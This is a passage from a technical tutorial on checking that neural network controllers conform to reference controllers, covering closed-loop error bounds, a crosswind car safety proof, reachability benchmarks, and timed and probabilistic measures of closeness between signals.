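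The property requires D to be zero, so the network has to conform to a specification that ignores the change in error, but the network published in the thesis still responds to this change. With D at zero and a tolerance of 0.085, the network's weights limit P to between about 0.915 and 0.985, so the P of 0.88 used in earlier examples would be too low. With P = 0.95, the largest deviation occurs when the robot is upright (an error of 0) and the change is 1. The original program then leaves the motors at 0, while the network outputs 0.0846, just within the tolerance.

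The property also covers tilts in both directions, but the York group's conformance proof covers only inputs from 0 to 1. For a reading of −0.4, the original program with P = 0.95 sets both motors to −0.38, which drives the wheels backwards. The published network ends with a ReLU function, so without scaling it cannot output a negative number. It outputs 0 here, a deviation of 0.38. The version of the property with a tolerance therefore holds only for readings that are between 0 and 1 and within the tilt limit. To cover both directions, the engineer would have to scale the readings from −maxAngle to maxAngle onto the network's range, scale its output back, and prove conformance for the scaled version.

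## Does a small output error keep the robot close to its intended motion?

Conformance compares N and S on the same inputs, but when each controls a moving robot, only their first input is sure to be the same. Suppose a Segway is leaning, and S would send its wheels a command of 0.50 but N sends 0.56. The wheels push slightly harder, so by the next cycle the robot leans at a different angle than it would have under S. N's second output then differs from S's both because N is inaccurate and because it is responding to a different reading.

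In control engineering, the plant is the physical system that a controller acts on. The plant and controller form a closed loop, because the plant's state feeds the controller and the controller's output changes that state. Whether the motions under N and S stay close depends on the whole loop as well as on ε.

### A tolerance for different inputs

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, studied this problem for networks that engineers keep retraining. They wanted to reuse the safety proof of an old network for its successor, so they needed to know how far apart the two robots could get. Their relation, (L, ε)-conformance, allows for different inputs from the start. Two controllers K₁ and K₂ satisfy it if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ in a given range,

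‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The outputs may therefore differ by up to ε plus L times the difference between the inputs.

A York-style proof already establishes this relation if S is not too steep. Suppose N is within ε of S on the same input, and the output of S never changes by more than L times the change in its input. (Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz.) Going from N(x₁) to S(x₂) by way of S(x₁) gives

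|N(x₁) − S(x₂)| ≤ |N(x₁) − S(x₁)| + |S(x₁) − S(x₂)| ≤ ε + L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The argument holds however steep N is. Conversely, setting x₁ = x₂ in (L, ε)-conformance gives the ordinary tolerance, so the two relations are equivalent when S is L-Lipschitz and has one output. With m outputs, the York tolerance applies to each output separately, while Habeeb and colleagues sum the differences, so ε becomes mε.

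For the angle controller with P = 0.88 and D = 0.1, L is 0.88, the larger of the two constants. If N receives an error of 0.54 and S receives 0.52, with the same change in error, their inputs differ by 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.085, their outputs can differ by at most 0.88 × 0.02 + 0.085 = 0.1026.

### How far apart after k steps?

Habeeb and colleagues use this relation to bound the distance between two closed loops with the same plant and the same starting state. They assume a linear plant, whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the controller's output, and A and B are fixed matrices. Let ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ be the largest factors by which these matrices can stretch a difference. If the two states are d apart, then one step later they are at most

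‖A‖ × d + ‖B‖ × (L × d + ε)

apart. The first term is the old distance after the plant has acted on it, and the second is the difference between the two controllers' outputs. With h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ × L, each step multiplies the distance by at most h and adds at most ‖B‖ × ε. Starting from zero, this gives

distance after k steps ≤ ‖B‖ × ε × (hᵏ − 1) / (h − 1)

or k × ‖B‖ × ε if h is exactly 1. When h is below 1, the bound never exceeds ‖B‖ × ε / (1 − h), however long the robot runs. When h is above 1, it grows exponentially.

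### A balancing robot with one number

A plant with a single number for its state shows how good this bound is. Let x be the tilt of a simple balancing robot, which grows by a fifth in each cycle if the motors do nothing:

x′ = 1.2x + u

x′ is the tilt in the next cycle. Under the specification S, u = −0.9x, so the next tilt is 1.2x − 0.9x = 0.3x. A tilt of 1 shrinks to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027.

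N outputs −0.9x + e, where the deviation e can change from cycle to cycle but always lies between −ε and ε. If d is the difference between the tilt under N and the tilt under S, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d′ = 0.3d + e

The deviation d is at most ε after one step, 1.3ε after two and 1.39ε after three. It never exceeds ε / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43ε, because the loop keeps only 30 per cent of the old deviation in each step.

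In Habeeb and colleagues' formula, ‖A‖ is 1.2, ‖B‖ is 1 and L is 0.9, so h is 2.1. After ten steps, their bound is ε × (2.1¹⁰ − 1) / 1.1, or about 1,515ε. With ε = 0.01, this limits the difference in tilt to about 15, compared with 0.0143 from the direct calculation.

The formula is so pessimistic because it uses only the sizes of the numbers, not their signs. S reduces the tilt because −0.9 has the opposite sign to 1.2, but L is 0.9 whether the controller computes −0.9x or +0.9x. A controller with u = +0.9x would push the robot further over, the next tilt would be 2.1x, and a constant deviation of ε would grow to 1,515ε in ten steps. A bound that uses only L to describe the controller must hold for this one too.

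### An unstable loop

With a weaker specification, u = −0.1x, the next tilt is 1.1x, so the motors slow the fall but don't stop it. The deviation follows d′ = 1.1d + e, so any existing deviation grows by 10 per cent each step. The table gives the largest possible difference in tilt for both specifications.

| Step | u = −0.9x, direct | u = −0.9x, general formula | u = −0.1x, direct | u = −0.1x, general formula |
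|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | ε | ε | ε |
| 5 | 1.43ε | 36ε | 6.1ε | 9.0ε |
| 10 | 1.43ε | 1,515ε | 15.9ε | 43ε |
| 20 | 1.43ε | 2.5 million ε | 57ε | 630ε |

The general formula ranks the two specifications in the wrong order. It gives the unstable loop the smaller bound because a weaker controller has a smaller L.

In the unstable loop, no tolerance above zero guarantees that the two robots stay close indefinitely. If both start exactly upright, S outputs 0 and its robot stays upright in the model. A network whose output differs from that of S by a constant 0.01 conforms to S within 0.01, but its robot's tilt reaches 11.6 after 50 steps.

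### Limits on the input range and the motors

The bound of 1.43ε assumes that N is within ε of S at every tilt the robot reaches, but a conformance proof covers only a limited input range. Suppose the proof covers tilts from −1 to 1 and the robot starts in that range. The next tilt is then at most 0.3 + ε in size, so the robot stays in the range for any ε up to 0.7. For a real robot, an engineer has to check separately that it stays in the range, because a single cycle outside voids the guarantee.

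Motors also have limits. If the balancing robot's motors can push with at most 1 in either direction, S can recover from a tilt of 4.9, but slowly, with the tilt falling to 4.88 and then 4.86. A network that pushes with 0.95 instead of 1 has an output error of only 0.05, but the tilt grows from 4.9 to 4.93, 4.97 and 5.01, and the robot falls over. With this limit, S recovers from any tilt below 5, and the network only from tilts below 4.75. Near the largest tilt the robot can recover from, a small output error can therefore make it fall when S would have kept it upright.

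### Near the target, but not at it

Even in the stable loop, N may never bring the robot fully upright. If N always outputs 0.07 more than S, the tilt settles at 0.1, the solution of x = 0.3x + 0.07. Under S it would shrink towards 0.

This can happen even if the deviation isn't constant. Suppose the network outputs 0 for small tilts, as the Segway network does for inputs near zero, and pushes back with 0.07 less force than S for larger ones. It still conforms within 0.07. If the robot starts with a tilt of 0.01, the network outputs 0 at first, and the tilt grows by a fifth in each cycle. Once the tilt passes 0.078, the network starts to push back, and the robot settles at a tilt of 0.1, where the network outputs −0.02 and the next tilt is 1.2 × 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.1.

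So if S brings the robot to its target, conformance shows only that N brings it into a region around the target, and the region's size is proportional to ε. A constant lean of a fraction of a degree may not matter for a Segway, but an error that small might matter for a robot that has to insert a pin into a hole.

Linear plants with exactly known parameters are the easy case. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems* (Zenati, 2026) introduces Keep-Close, a method for plants with nonlinear behaviour, time delays and unmodelled dynamics. It analyses how far such a system, under a neural controller, deviates from a robust reference model.

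### Merging two networks into one

For two networks, nobody has a formula from which to read off L, so Habeeb and colleagues check (L, ε)-conformance with a solver. They merge the networks into a larger one that takes both inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has two outputs:

- δ, the difference between the inputs
- γ, the difference between the two networks' outputs

The merged network contains the original networks side by side. To measure differences, the construction adds pairs of ReLU nodes, like *above* and *below* in the extended Segway network, and sums their outputs. Other nodes carry δ unchanged through the remaining layers so that it arrives together with γ. If one network has fewer layers, the construction adds layers that copy their inputs.

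The solver then searches for a pair of inputs with γ ≥ Lδ + ε. If none exists, the networks are (L, ε)-conformant. For example, suppose the inputs differ by δ = 0.2 and the outputs by γ = 0.3. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is a violation because 0.3 is more than 0.25. If ε is 0.2 instead, the bound rises to 0.4 and the same pair is not a violation.

The merged network has twice as many inputs as either original, because the solver has to consider every pair of inputs. When the specification's L is known, the York comparison on equal inputs avoids this extra work.

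### The rocket experiments

Habeeb and colleagues tested their method on a simulated rocket landing, in which a network sets the thrust based on the rocket's height and velocity. They trained five networks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The smallest has two hidden layers with 900 nodes in total, and the largest has six with 1,600. They compared every pair of networks for heights from 0 to 60 and velocities from 0 to 40, using a solver called nnenum on an ordinary laptop processor.

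When two networks did not conform, the solver usually found a violation within seconds. Proving conformance took longer because the solver had to rule out every pair of inputs. The time increased with the size of the merged network, but the values of L and ε had little effect on it. For eight pairs of aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 nodes, every check took less than a second.

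Another test used a tiny network with two nodes per layer, whose weights and biases were randomly changed by a fixed amount. The ε needed for conformance rose steeply with the size of the change. A small change in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the outputs, so a retrained network needs a new check even if its weights have hardly changed.

To compare the bound with actual motion, Habeeb and colleagues started two copies of the rocket at a height of 60 and a velocity of 40, with a different network in each. They used L = 1, ε = 2 and two versions of the plant. In the second version, height and velocity each shrink by a fifth per step before the other effects, which is unrealistic for a rocket but brings h below 1. The distance is the difference in height plus the difference in velocity. They report the bounds for step 10, and the same formula gives those for step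 100:

| Plant | h | Bound at step 10 | Bound at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.101 | 3.20 | about 29,900 |
| Second version | 0.901 | 1.31 | 2.02 |

The observed distance was always below the bound, by a wider margin for the first plant. In that plant, ‖A‖ alone is 1.001, so h is above 1 for every L and the bound grows exponentially no matter how well the networks control the rocket. Each step lasts a thousandth of a second, so a bound that is useful for ten steps covers only a hundredth of a second of flight. Habeeb and colleagues name tighter bounds as future work.

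The experiments also showed that networks can satisfy the relation for several combinations of L and ε. On a bounded input range, an engineer can choose a smaller L and compensate with a larger ε. The smallest L gave the tightest bound in the tests, which makes sense because the formula raises h to the power k but only multiplies by ε.

An engineer can reuse the old system's safety proof if the bound is smaller than the system's safety margin. For example, if the proof shows that the old rocket stays at least 5 units from every unsafe state for ten steps, a bound of 3.20 shows that the new rocket is also safe for those ten steps.

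### Deriving the tolerance from a safety goal

An engineer can also start with the largest acceptable error in the motion and work back to ε. If the balancing robot's tilt may differ from the intended tilt by at most 0.1, then ε / 0.7 must be at most 0.1, so the network has to conform within 0.07.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, apply this idea to a car on a straight road in a crosswind, using the specification language Vehicle. One part of the proof shows that every controller with a certain property keeps the car on the road, and the other shows that the network has this property.

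The car's position is its distance from the middle of the road, whose edges are at −3 and 3. The wind speed can change by at most 1 in each step, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. In each step:

- new wind speed = wind speed + shift
- new position = position + velocity + new wind speed
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + network output

The network receives the new reading, x, and the previous one, y. The software stores the previous reading, so the network itself needs no memory. The required property is

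|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are between −3.25 and 3.25

This is conformance in different words. The specification is S(x, y) = y − 2x, a linear formula like that of the Segway's angle controller, and the tolerance is 1.25. (The property excludes a deviation of exactly 1.25, but the argument below also works if it is included.)

### Why the car stays on the road

The full proof is by induction. It shows that the car starts in a safe situation and that each step from a safe situation leads to another. The proof can define "safe" using the forecast, position + velocity + wind speed, which is where the car will be in the next step if the wind doesn't change. Position alone is not enough, since a car at the edge of the road may be moving outwards.

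A situation is safe if the position has magnitude at most 3, the forecast has magnitude at most 2, and the last reading is within 0.25 of the position. A car at rest in the middle of the road, in still air and with an accurate reading, meets all three conditions. We next consider what happens to any safe situation after one step.

The new position is the forecast plus the shift in the wind. Its size is at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road.

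Second, both readings are within 0.25 of positions on the road, so they lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The network's property therefore applies, and the network outputs y − 2x + r, where the deviation r is between −1.25 and 1.25.

Third, adding this output to the old velocity and simplifying gives

new forecast = (previous sensor error) − 2 × (new sensor error) + r

The old position, velocity and wind speed have cancelled out. The new forecast is at most 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2 in size, so the new situation is also safe, and the same argument applies to it.

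The calculation also shows where the tolerance comes from. The road allows 3 units on each side, and the possible disturbances use them up completely:

| Disturbance | Largest contribution to the position |
|---|---|
| Shift in the wind | 1 |
| Error in the newer reading, counted twice | 0.5 |
| Error in the older reading | 0.25 |
| Deviation of the network from y − 2x | 1.25 |
| Total | 3 |

With a worse sensor, whose error can reach 0.4, sensor error would take up 1.2 units instead of 0.75, and the tolerance for the network would shrink to 0.8. If the sensor error could reach two thirds, the tolerance would be zero. With the original sensor, a network error of 1.35 at the wrong moment could put the car at 3.1.

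The proof holds for any number of steps. It limits how fast the wind changes but not the wind speed, because the car's velocity cancels a steady wind. It also shows that two cars in the same wind and with the same sensor errors, one under N and one under S, are never more than 1.25 apart, since their positions differ only in the term r. In this loop, a deviation affects the position only once.

### Checking the network's property

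Daggitt and colleagues proved the road result in four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. Vehicle passes the network property to Marabou. In a June 2026 talk, Daggitt showed the two generated queries, one for outputs that are too high and one for outputs that are too low. Each covers the whole square of inputs.

Each query contains a linear condition on the two inputs and the output, such as "output + 2x − y is at least 1.25". Marabou can therefore compare N with a linear S without the extra nodes that the extended Segway network needed to calculate S.

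The method also works for systems that change continuously. The same paper uses Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller is safe for an unlimited time, with the plant modelled by differential equations. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first result of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. They acknowledge that anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the Vehicle compiler as well as the proof assistant.

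### Following every possible motion

An engineer can also verify the whole loop without a reference controller. The most automatic method is reachability analysis. A tool starts with a set of possible initial states and repeatedly calculates a set that contains every state the robot could reach next. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the period covered.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. One of the tools, CORA, verified 14 of its 23 test cases, found violations in seven and could not decide two. Some of its results were:

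| Benchmark | Period covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from the one ahead | 5 s | Verified | 3 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 5 s | Verified | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | Verified | 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | Verified | 2 s |
| Airplane staying within limits | 2 s | Violation found | 7 s |
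| Pole balancing on a cart | 10 s | Verified for a smaller range of starting states | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

The pole on a cart is the system most like a Segway. The network has to bring the pole almost exactly upright within 8 seconds and keep it there until 10 seconds have passed. CORA could verify this only after its developers reduced each range of starting positions, angles and speeds to 40 per cent of its original width.

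In the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft appeared stable, but the calculated set of reachable states "explodes over time", as Sasaki and colleagues put it. As with the balancing robot's bound of 1,515ε, each step of the calculation overestimates the possible motion a little, and the next step starts from the overestimate. The two obstacle results show that training can help. The developers trained the second controller on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first.

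Reachability tools work directly with nonlinear plants and need no specification for the controller to imitate. When they find a violation, they can show the motion that leads to it. But their guarantees usually cover only the period analysed. The quadrotor result, for example, covers only the first 5 seconds of flight from certain starting states.

### Proving safety for an unlimited time

Differential dynamic logic is a language for proofs about programs that control moving objects. It combines program steps with differential equations, so one proof can cover both the controller's decisions and the motion between them. Such a proof can use induction to cover unlimited time, like the proof for the car in the crosswind.

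Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use it for a car that follows another on a single-lane highway. They define which actions are safe in each situation and prove, with the proof assistant KeYmaera X, that a car that always chooses a safe action never collides. They don't require the network to imitate a particular controller.

Stopping distances determine which actions are safe. Suppose, for illustration, that two cars travel at 30 metres per second, the rear car can reliably brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the front car might brake at 10. The rear car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car needs 45, so the gap between them must be more than 45 metres. If the rear car keeps its speed and might not react again for a second, the gap must be 30 metres longer. At a gap of 60 metres, braking is therefore safe, but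 keeping the same speed is not.

The network chooses whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. If it picks a safe action in every situation from which the car can still stop in time, the proof guarantees that the car will never crash into the one in front, however long the trip.

The first network that Prebet and colleagues trained did not meet this condition. It has two hidden layers of 256 nodes, and it had no crashes in 1,000 runs of the standard simulation, according to their slides. The solver took 3.6 hours to list every region of inputs with an unsafe action, and found 14,917 such regions. When Prebet and colleagues started simulations from these regions, they observed 538 crashes that braking would have avoided. The network also crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations that started from safe states and had the car in front brake hard. Cars in the standard simulation rarely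 brake hard, so the network had never learned to respond.

Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network with frequent emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car in front, but the solver still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. So neither network has the unlimited guarantee by itself. They also tested two ways to enforce safe actions while the first network was driving. One replaces an unsafe action with braking, and the other lets the network choose only among the safe actions. Both reduced crashes to zero, even when the car in front braked hard.

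A proof in differential dynamic logic holds for the mathematical model, which the simulator didn't always match. In the simulator's original settings, for example, the "brake" action could make a slow car accelerate, because it only lowered the target speed, which could still be above the car's actual speed. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting before training their networks. In 221 simulations with the second network, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared when the simulator calculated motion in smaller time steps.

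### Combining safe actions with a tolerance

A set of safe actions can also provide a tolerance for conformance. Prebet and colleagues introduce their method with a car that must keep its position p above zero and can set its velocity v to any value once per second. A velocity is safe if the position one second later, p + v, is above zero.

Suppose that S always halves the distance to zero by choosing v = −p/2. S is safe, but no fixed tolerance makes every conforming network safe, because the largest safe error shrinks as the car approaches zero. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.1, S moves the car to 0.05, while N may move it to −0.05.

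Suppose S instead moves the car halfway to position 0.2 at each step, so v = (0.2 − p)/2. The next position under S is (p + 0.2)/2, which is above 0.1 whenever p is above zero. A network whose output is within 0.1 of S's therefore keeps the car above zero forever. The specification may have to be less ambitious than the original to leave room for the network's errors.

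## How else can closeness between two systems be defined?

Conformance within ε compares outputs in order and ignores when they occur. Other definitions also limit differences in timing, or compare how often two systems meet a requirement. Two signals help to tell these definitions apart. Signal A is 0 until 1.00 seconds and 1 from then on, and signal B makes the same step at 1.05 seconds.

Suppose a sensor reading starts at 0 and rises by 1 per second. Controller A switches a motor on when the reading reaches 1.00, and controller B does so when it reaches 1.05. Many engineers would call the two controllers close. But between 1.00 and 1.05 seconds, A's output is 1 and B's is 0, so the outputs differ by 1 if we compare them instant by instant. The difference would still be 1 if the controllers switched a microsecond apart. *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures* (2020) uses a pair of steps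 like this to show why signals with jumps need another measure of distance.

Whether this pair conforms under conf(ε) depends on which events the controllers send. If both send an output in every cycle, at 100 cycles per second, their outputs differ by 1 in the five cycles from 1.00 to 1.04 seconds, so they conform only at a tolerance of 1 or more. If the only event is the switch, their traces are identical, and would be even if B switched an hour late.

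### Separate tolerances for value and time

*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines closeness with separate tolerances for time, τ, and value, ε. Two signals are (τ, ε)-close if, for every point of either signal, the other signal has a point less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value.

With τ = 0.1, A and B are close for every ε above zero, because every point on one signal has a point with exactly the same value on the other within 0.1 seconds. (ε cannot be zero because the inequalities are strict.) For example, at 1.02 seconds A is 1, and B reaches 1 only 0.03 seconds later. B is still 0 at 1.02 seconds, and A was 0 just before 1.00. With τ = 0.04, B has no equal value within 0.04 seconds of the start of A's step, so ε would have to be greater than 1.

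Abbas and colleagues wanted this leeway because small delays are normal when engineers turn a model into a working system. In one of their examples, a fuel controller for a car engine uses look-up tables, while its simplified model uses polynomials. The two compute slightly different values and take different amounts of time to do so.

For a fixed τ, an engineer can calculate the smallest sufficient ε for two recorded signals by finding the smallest difference in value within the time window for each point, then taking the largest of these over all points. The formula in the paper swaps the minimum and maximum. Taken literally, it would give a distance of zero to two signals that agree for a while and then separate permanently.

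### Testing by searching for a violation

Abbas and colleagues compare two systems by running both from the same starting conditions with the same inputs and searching for a run in which their signals are not close enough. Their tool, S-TaLiRo, gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the signals are close enough and negative if they are not. The search uses these scores to choose the next inputs and sometimes accepts a worse score so that it doesn't get stuck.

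This method requires running both systems but doesn't need their equations. Abbas and colleagues used it to compare a simple model of an automatic transmission with a commercial engine model with 56 state variables and many components whose workings are hidden. With τ at 0.0005 seconds, the smallest ε for which the search found no violation was about 4.88. The outputs were engine speed in revolutions per minute and vehicle speed in miles per hour, so this ε has the same mixed-units problem as conf(ε).

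A violation proves that two systems are not close, but a search can miss one, so a failed search doesn't prove that the systems are close. In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues made 15 altered versions of a model with 16 operating modes. For each version, they ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests each, looking for runs in which the altered model and the original were in different modes for more than half a second. For one version, 13 searches found a violation and seven did not.

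For three other versions, none of the 20 searches found a violation. Abbas and colleagues conclude that these three conform. That is plausible after 10,000 tests each, but a rare violation could still exist. In theory, the probability of finding an existing violation approaches 1 as the search continues, but a real search has to stop. It also covers only a fixed test duration and inputs that a few parameters can describe. The York method covers every input in the range, but only for a controller whose formula is known.

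### Discrete actions

A thermostat has a continuous output, the temperature, and discrete actions such as switching the heating off. Ordinary (τ, ε)-closeness compares only the temperatures, so two thermostats can be close even if one sends *OFF* after 2 seconds and the other sends nothing.

Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016), in *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata*, include actions in the comparison. Hybrid input/output automata are models that combine continuous change with discrete inputs and outputs. The paper represents each action as an extra signal that is infinite at the moment of the action and 0 otherwise. The distance between an action and its absence is therefore infinite, which exceeds any ε, while two occurrences of the same action are at distance 0. Each *OFF* in one system therefore needs an *OFF* in the other within τ. If A and B are *switch on*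 actions at 1.00 and 1.05 seconds, they pass with τ = 0.1.

This is closer to the York relation, which also compares events, but it is less strict than that relation about the number of events. If one thermostat sends *OFF* twice within τ of a single *OFF* from the other, both of its *OFF* events can match that single one. Under conf(ε), the traces would fail because their lengths differ.

The two relations also differ when a system can respond to the same input in more than one way. In Mohaqeqi and Mousavi's printed definition, every behaviour of the specification needs a close behaviour of the implementation. Conf(ε) follows refinement in requiring the reverse, that every behaviour of the implementation has a close behaviour of the specification. Suppose a specification allows steering −30 or 30 degrees around an obstacle. A network that always steers 30 would fail the printed definition,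 while a controller that may steer −30, 30 or straight ahead could pass. The direction of the requirement makes no difference when both systems have exactly one behaviour for each input.

Mohaqeqi and Mousavi prove that their tolerances add up along a chain of systems, as the tolerances in conf(ε) do. If one system is (0.1, 0.05)-close to a second, and the second is (0.2, 0.03)-close to a third, then the first is (0.3, 0.08)-close to the third.

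### The Skorokhod distance

Because (τ, ε)-closeness matches each point separately, it can lose the order of events. Suppose one controller accelerates briefly (an output of 1) and then brakes briefly (−1), while another brakes first and then accelerates, all within a tenth of a second. With τ = 0.1, every value of one signal appears in the other within the time window, so the signals are close for every positive ε. (Abbas and colleagues can also have the comparison count jumps between modes, which would expose the difference if the jumps are observable.)

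The Skorokhod distance preserves the order. It allows us to stretch and compress the time axis of one signal, but not to cut it or run it backwards. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, call such a change a retiming, r, and define the distance between signals x and y as the smallest value, over all retimings, of

max( largest |r(t) − t| , largest |x(r(t)) − y(t)| )

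The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest difference in value after the shift. For A and B, a retiming that moves one step onto the other shifts time by 0.05 and leaves no difference in value. Any retiming that doesn't line up the steps leaves a difference of 1, so the distance is 0.05. For the controllers that accelerate and brake in opposite orders, no retiming can line up both pulses, so the distance is 1.

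The distance combines time and value in one number, so it depends on their units. With time in milliseconds, lining up A and B would take a time shift of 50, and the distance would be 1. Engineers therefore have to scale time and values first, so that a difference of 1 matters equally in both.

Two signals that are close in this sense also have similar properties. For instance, if a signal rises above 0.9 by 1.00 seconds, every signal within 0.05 of it rises above 0.85 by 1.05 seconds. Deshmukh and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for a logic of timed properties. The limits in a property become looser, but its structure stays the same, so a property such as "accelerate, then brake" keeps its order.

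Calculating the distance takes more work than comparing values instant by instant. For two signals made of straight segments, the time to check a given bound grows with the product of their segment counts. Deshmukh and colleagues reduce this time by matching each segment only with nearby ones, which can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. To test systems, they search for inputs that make the distance large, and stop when they find a violation or run out of attempts. (The printed algorithm continues while no violation has been found or attempts remain, so it would never stop for two systems that are close.) In one case, two models that differed only in their numerical solver deviated enough to violate a settling-time requirement.

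### How often each system meets a deadline

Sensor noise and random starting positions make a robot's runs differ even under the same controller. Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore compare the probabilities that two systems satisfy a given property. The systems conform for a set of properties if these probabilities differ by less than a constant c for every property in the set.

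Each deadline t defines a property, "the signal has risen by time t". If A is the only possible run of the first system and B the only possible run of the second, then at a deadline of 1.02 seconds the first system satisfies the property with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. The systems therefore do not conform for any c up to 1. If the time of the step is instead uniformly distributed between 0.50 and 1.50 seconds in the first system and between 0.55 and 1.55 in the second, the average delay is the same, but the probabilities differ by at most 0.05 at any deadline, so the systems conform with c = 0.1.

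Wang and colleagues used this definition in an early comparison of neural controllers with a conventional one. The controllers had to keep a simulated car in its lane at 15 metres per second. The conventional controller was model-predictive, meaning it solves an optimisation problem about the car's future motion at every step. This takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained networks with 30, 45, 60 and 300 neurons per layer to imitate it. The car started at a random distance of up to 1 metre from its intended path, with random speeds and angles. The researchers measured how long the car took to come within a fixed distance of the path.

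The test draws runs from both systems and measures the largest gap between the two distributions of times. It continues until it can decide, with 95 or 99 per cent confidence, whether the true gap is below c. The network with 30 neurons per layer failed at every c tested, from 0.05 to 0.40, and each failure took at most a few dozen runs to establish. The network with 45 neurons passed at 0.40 but failed at 0.25 and below. Its measured gap was about 0.36, so close to 0.40 that the test needed about 10,000 runs for 99 per cent confidence.

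In a separate comparison with 200 runs per controller, the gaps were:

| Neurons per layer | Largest gap from the model-predictive controller |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 |
| 45 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.35 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a large enough network can replace the model-predictive controller, and they attribute the result for 300 neurons to overfitting. The measured gaps are weak evidence for both conclusions. A gap of 0.31 could mean that one controller meets some deadline in 90 per cent of runs and the other in 59 per cent. With 200 runs each, chance alone can shift a measured gap by more than 0.1, so 0.31 and 0.35 are practically the same result. The property is also weaker than "settling" in the usual sense, because it requires the car to reach the path but not to stay there.

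### How far apart individual runs are

Two systems can satisfy a property equally often and still behave differently. If one robot always passes an obstacle on the left and another always passes it on the right, both avoid it with probability 1. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to Wang and colleagues' definition and propose comparing individual runs. Under their definition, two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if the distance between their runs is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

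The engineer chooses which distance measure to use. A and B are 1 apart when measured by their largest difference at any instant, but 0.05 apart under the Skorokhod distance.

The result also depends on how the engineer pairs the runs. Suppose a system produces a step whose height is random, evenly spread between 0 and 1. Two independent runs differ by at most 0.1 with a probability of only 19 per cent, so the system would hardly conform to itself. Starting both runs from the same state with the same noise avoids much of this problem.

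To estimate ε, Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the distances are distributed. They run the two systems many times and sort the distances between paired runs. For 700 pairs of runs and a δ of 0.05, ε is the 666th smallest distance, and the distance between a new pair will be at most ε with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

Qin and colleagues applied this to two learned lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, during a 180-degree left turn. The estimate for ε was 1.88, and 96 per cent of the 300 test pairs were within it. The car was supposed to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre. They prove that if the first system satisfies such a property with a margin of at least ε, the second system satisfies it too. Here the first car would have to stay within 2.25 − 1.88 = 0.37 of the centre. It started up to 1 away,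 so most runs break this condition at the start, and the theorem guarantees little about the second car.

The same thing happened with a simpler simulated vehicle. The first controller met its requirement with a margin of 0.30 in 95 per cent of runs, but ε was 0.71, so the theorem guaranteed the second controller only a margin of −0.41, which allows violations. But in the simulations, the second controller's margin was 0.11. As with the bounds for closed loops, a guarantee based only on distance can be too weak to confirm that a safe controller is safe.

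### Approximate refinement in Event-B

Event-B is a method for developing a system through increasingly detailed models. Each model has variables and events that change them. To prove that a detailed model refines an abstract one, the engineer states a gluing invariant, a condition that links the variables of the two models, and shows that every event preserves it.

In exact refinement, the invariant might state that the motor command m in the detailed model equals the command a in the abstract one. An approximate version replaces the equality with

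|m − a| ≤ ε

Guillaume Dupont and colleagues have used approximate refinement in Event-B for systems that combine software with continuous physical behaviour. The refinement invariant requires the two systems' variables to differ by at most ε at the same moment. For A and B, it fails between 1.00 and 1.05 seconds unless ε is at least 1.

Either the original model or its replacement can be the approximate one. An engineer may start with an exact controller and approximate it, as the York group does when it replaces a formula with a network. Or the engineer may start with a simplified model, such as a linear plant, and later replace it with a more accurate nonlinear one. In both cases, a limit that holds for the first model must be widened by the tolerance ε to hold for the second. If a value a in the first model must stay below 0.9 and ε is 0.085, the corresponding value m in the second stays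 below 0.985.

Unlike conf(ε), the invariant can also relate variables inside the two models that never appear in a trace. This makes it useful for controllers with memory, but someone has to find an invariant that every event preserves.

### Two versions of the same network

Engineers often compress a network to save memory, for example by rounding its weights, or retrain it on new data. They then want to know whether the new version still behaves like the old one. Two networks N and M are ε-close on a range of inputs if

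|N(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in the range

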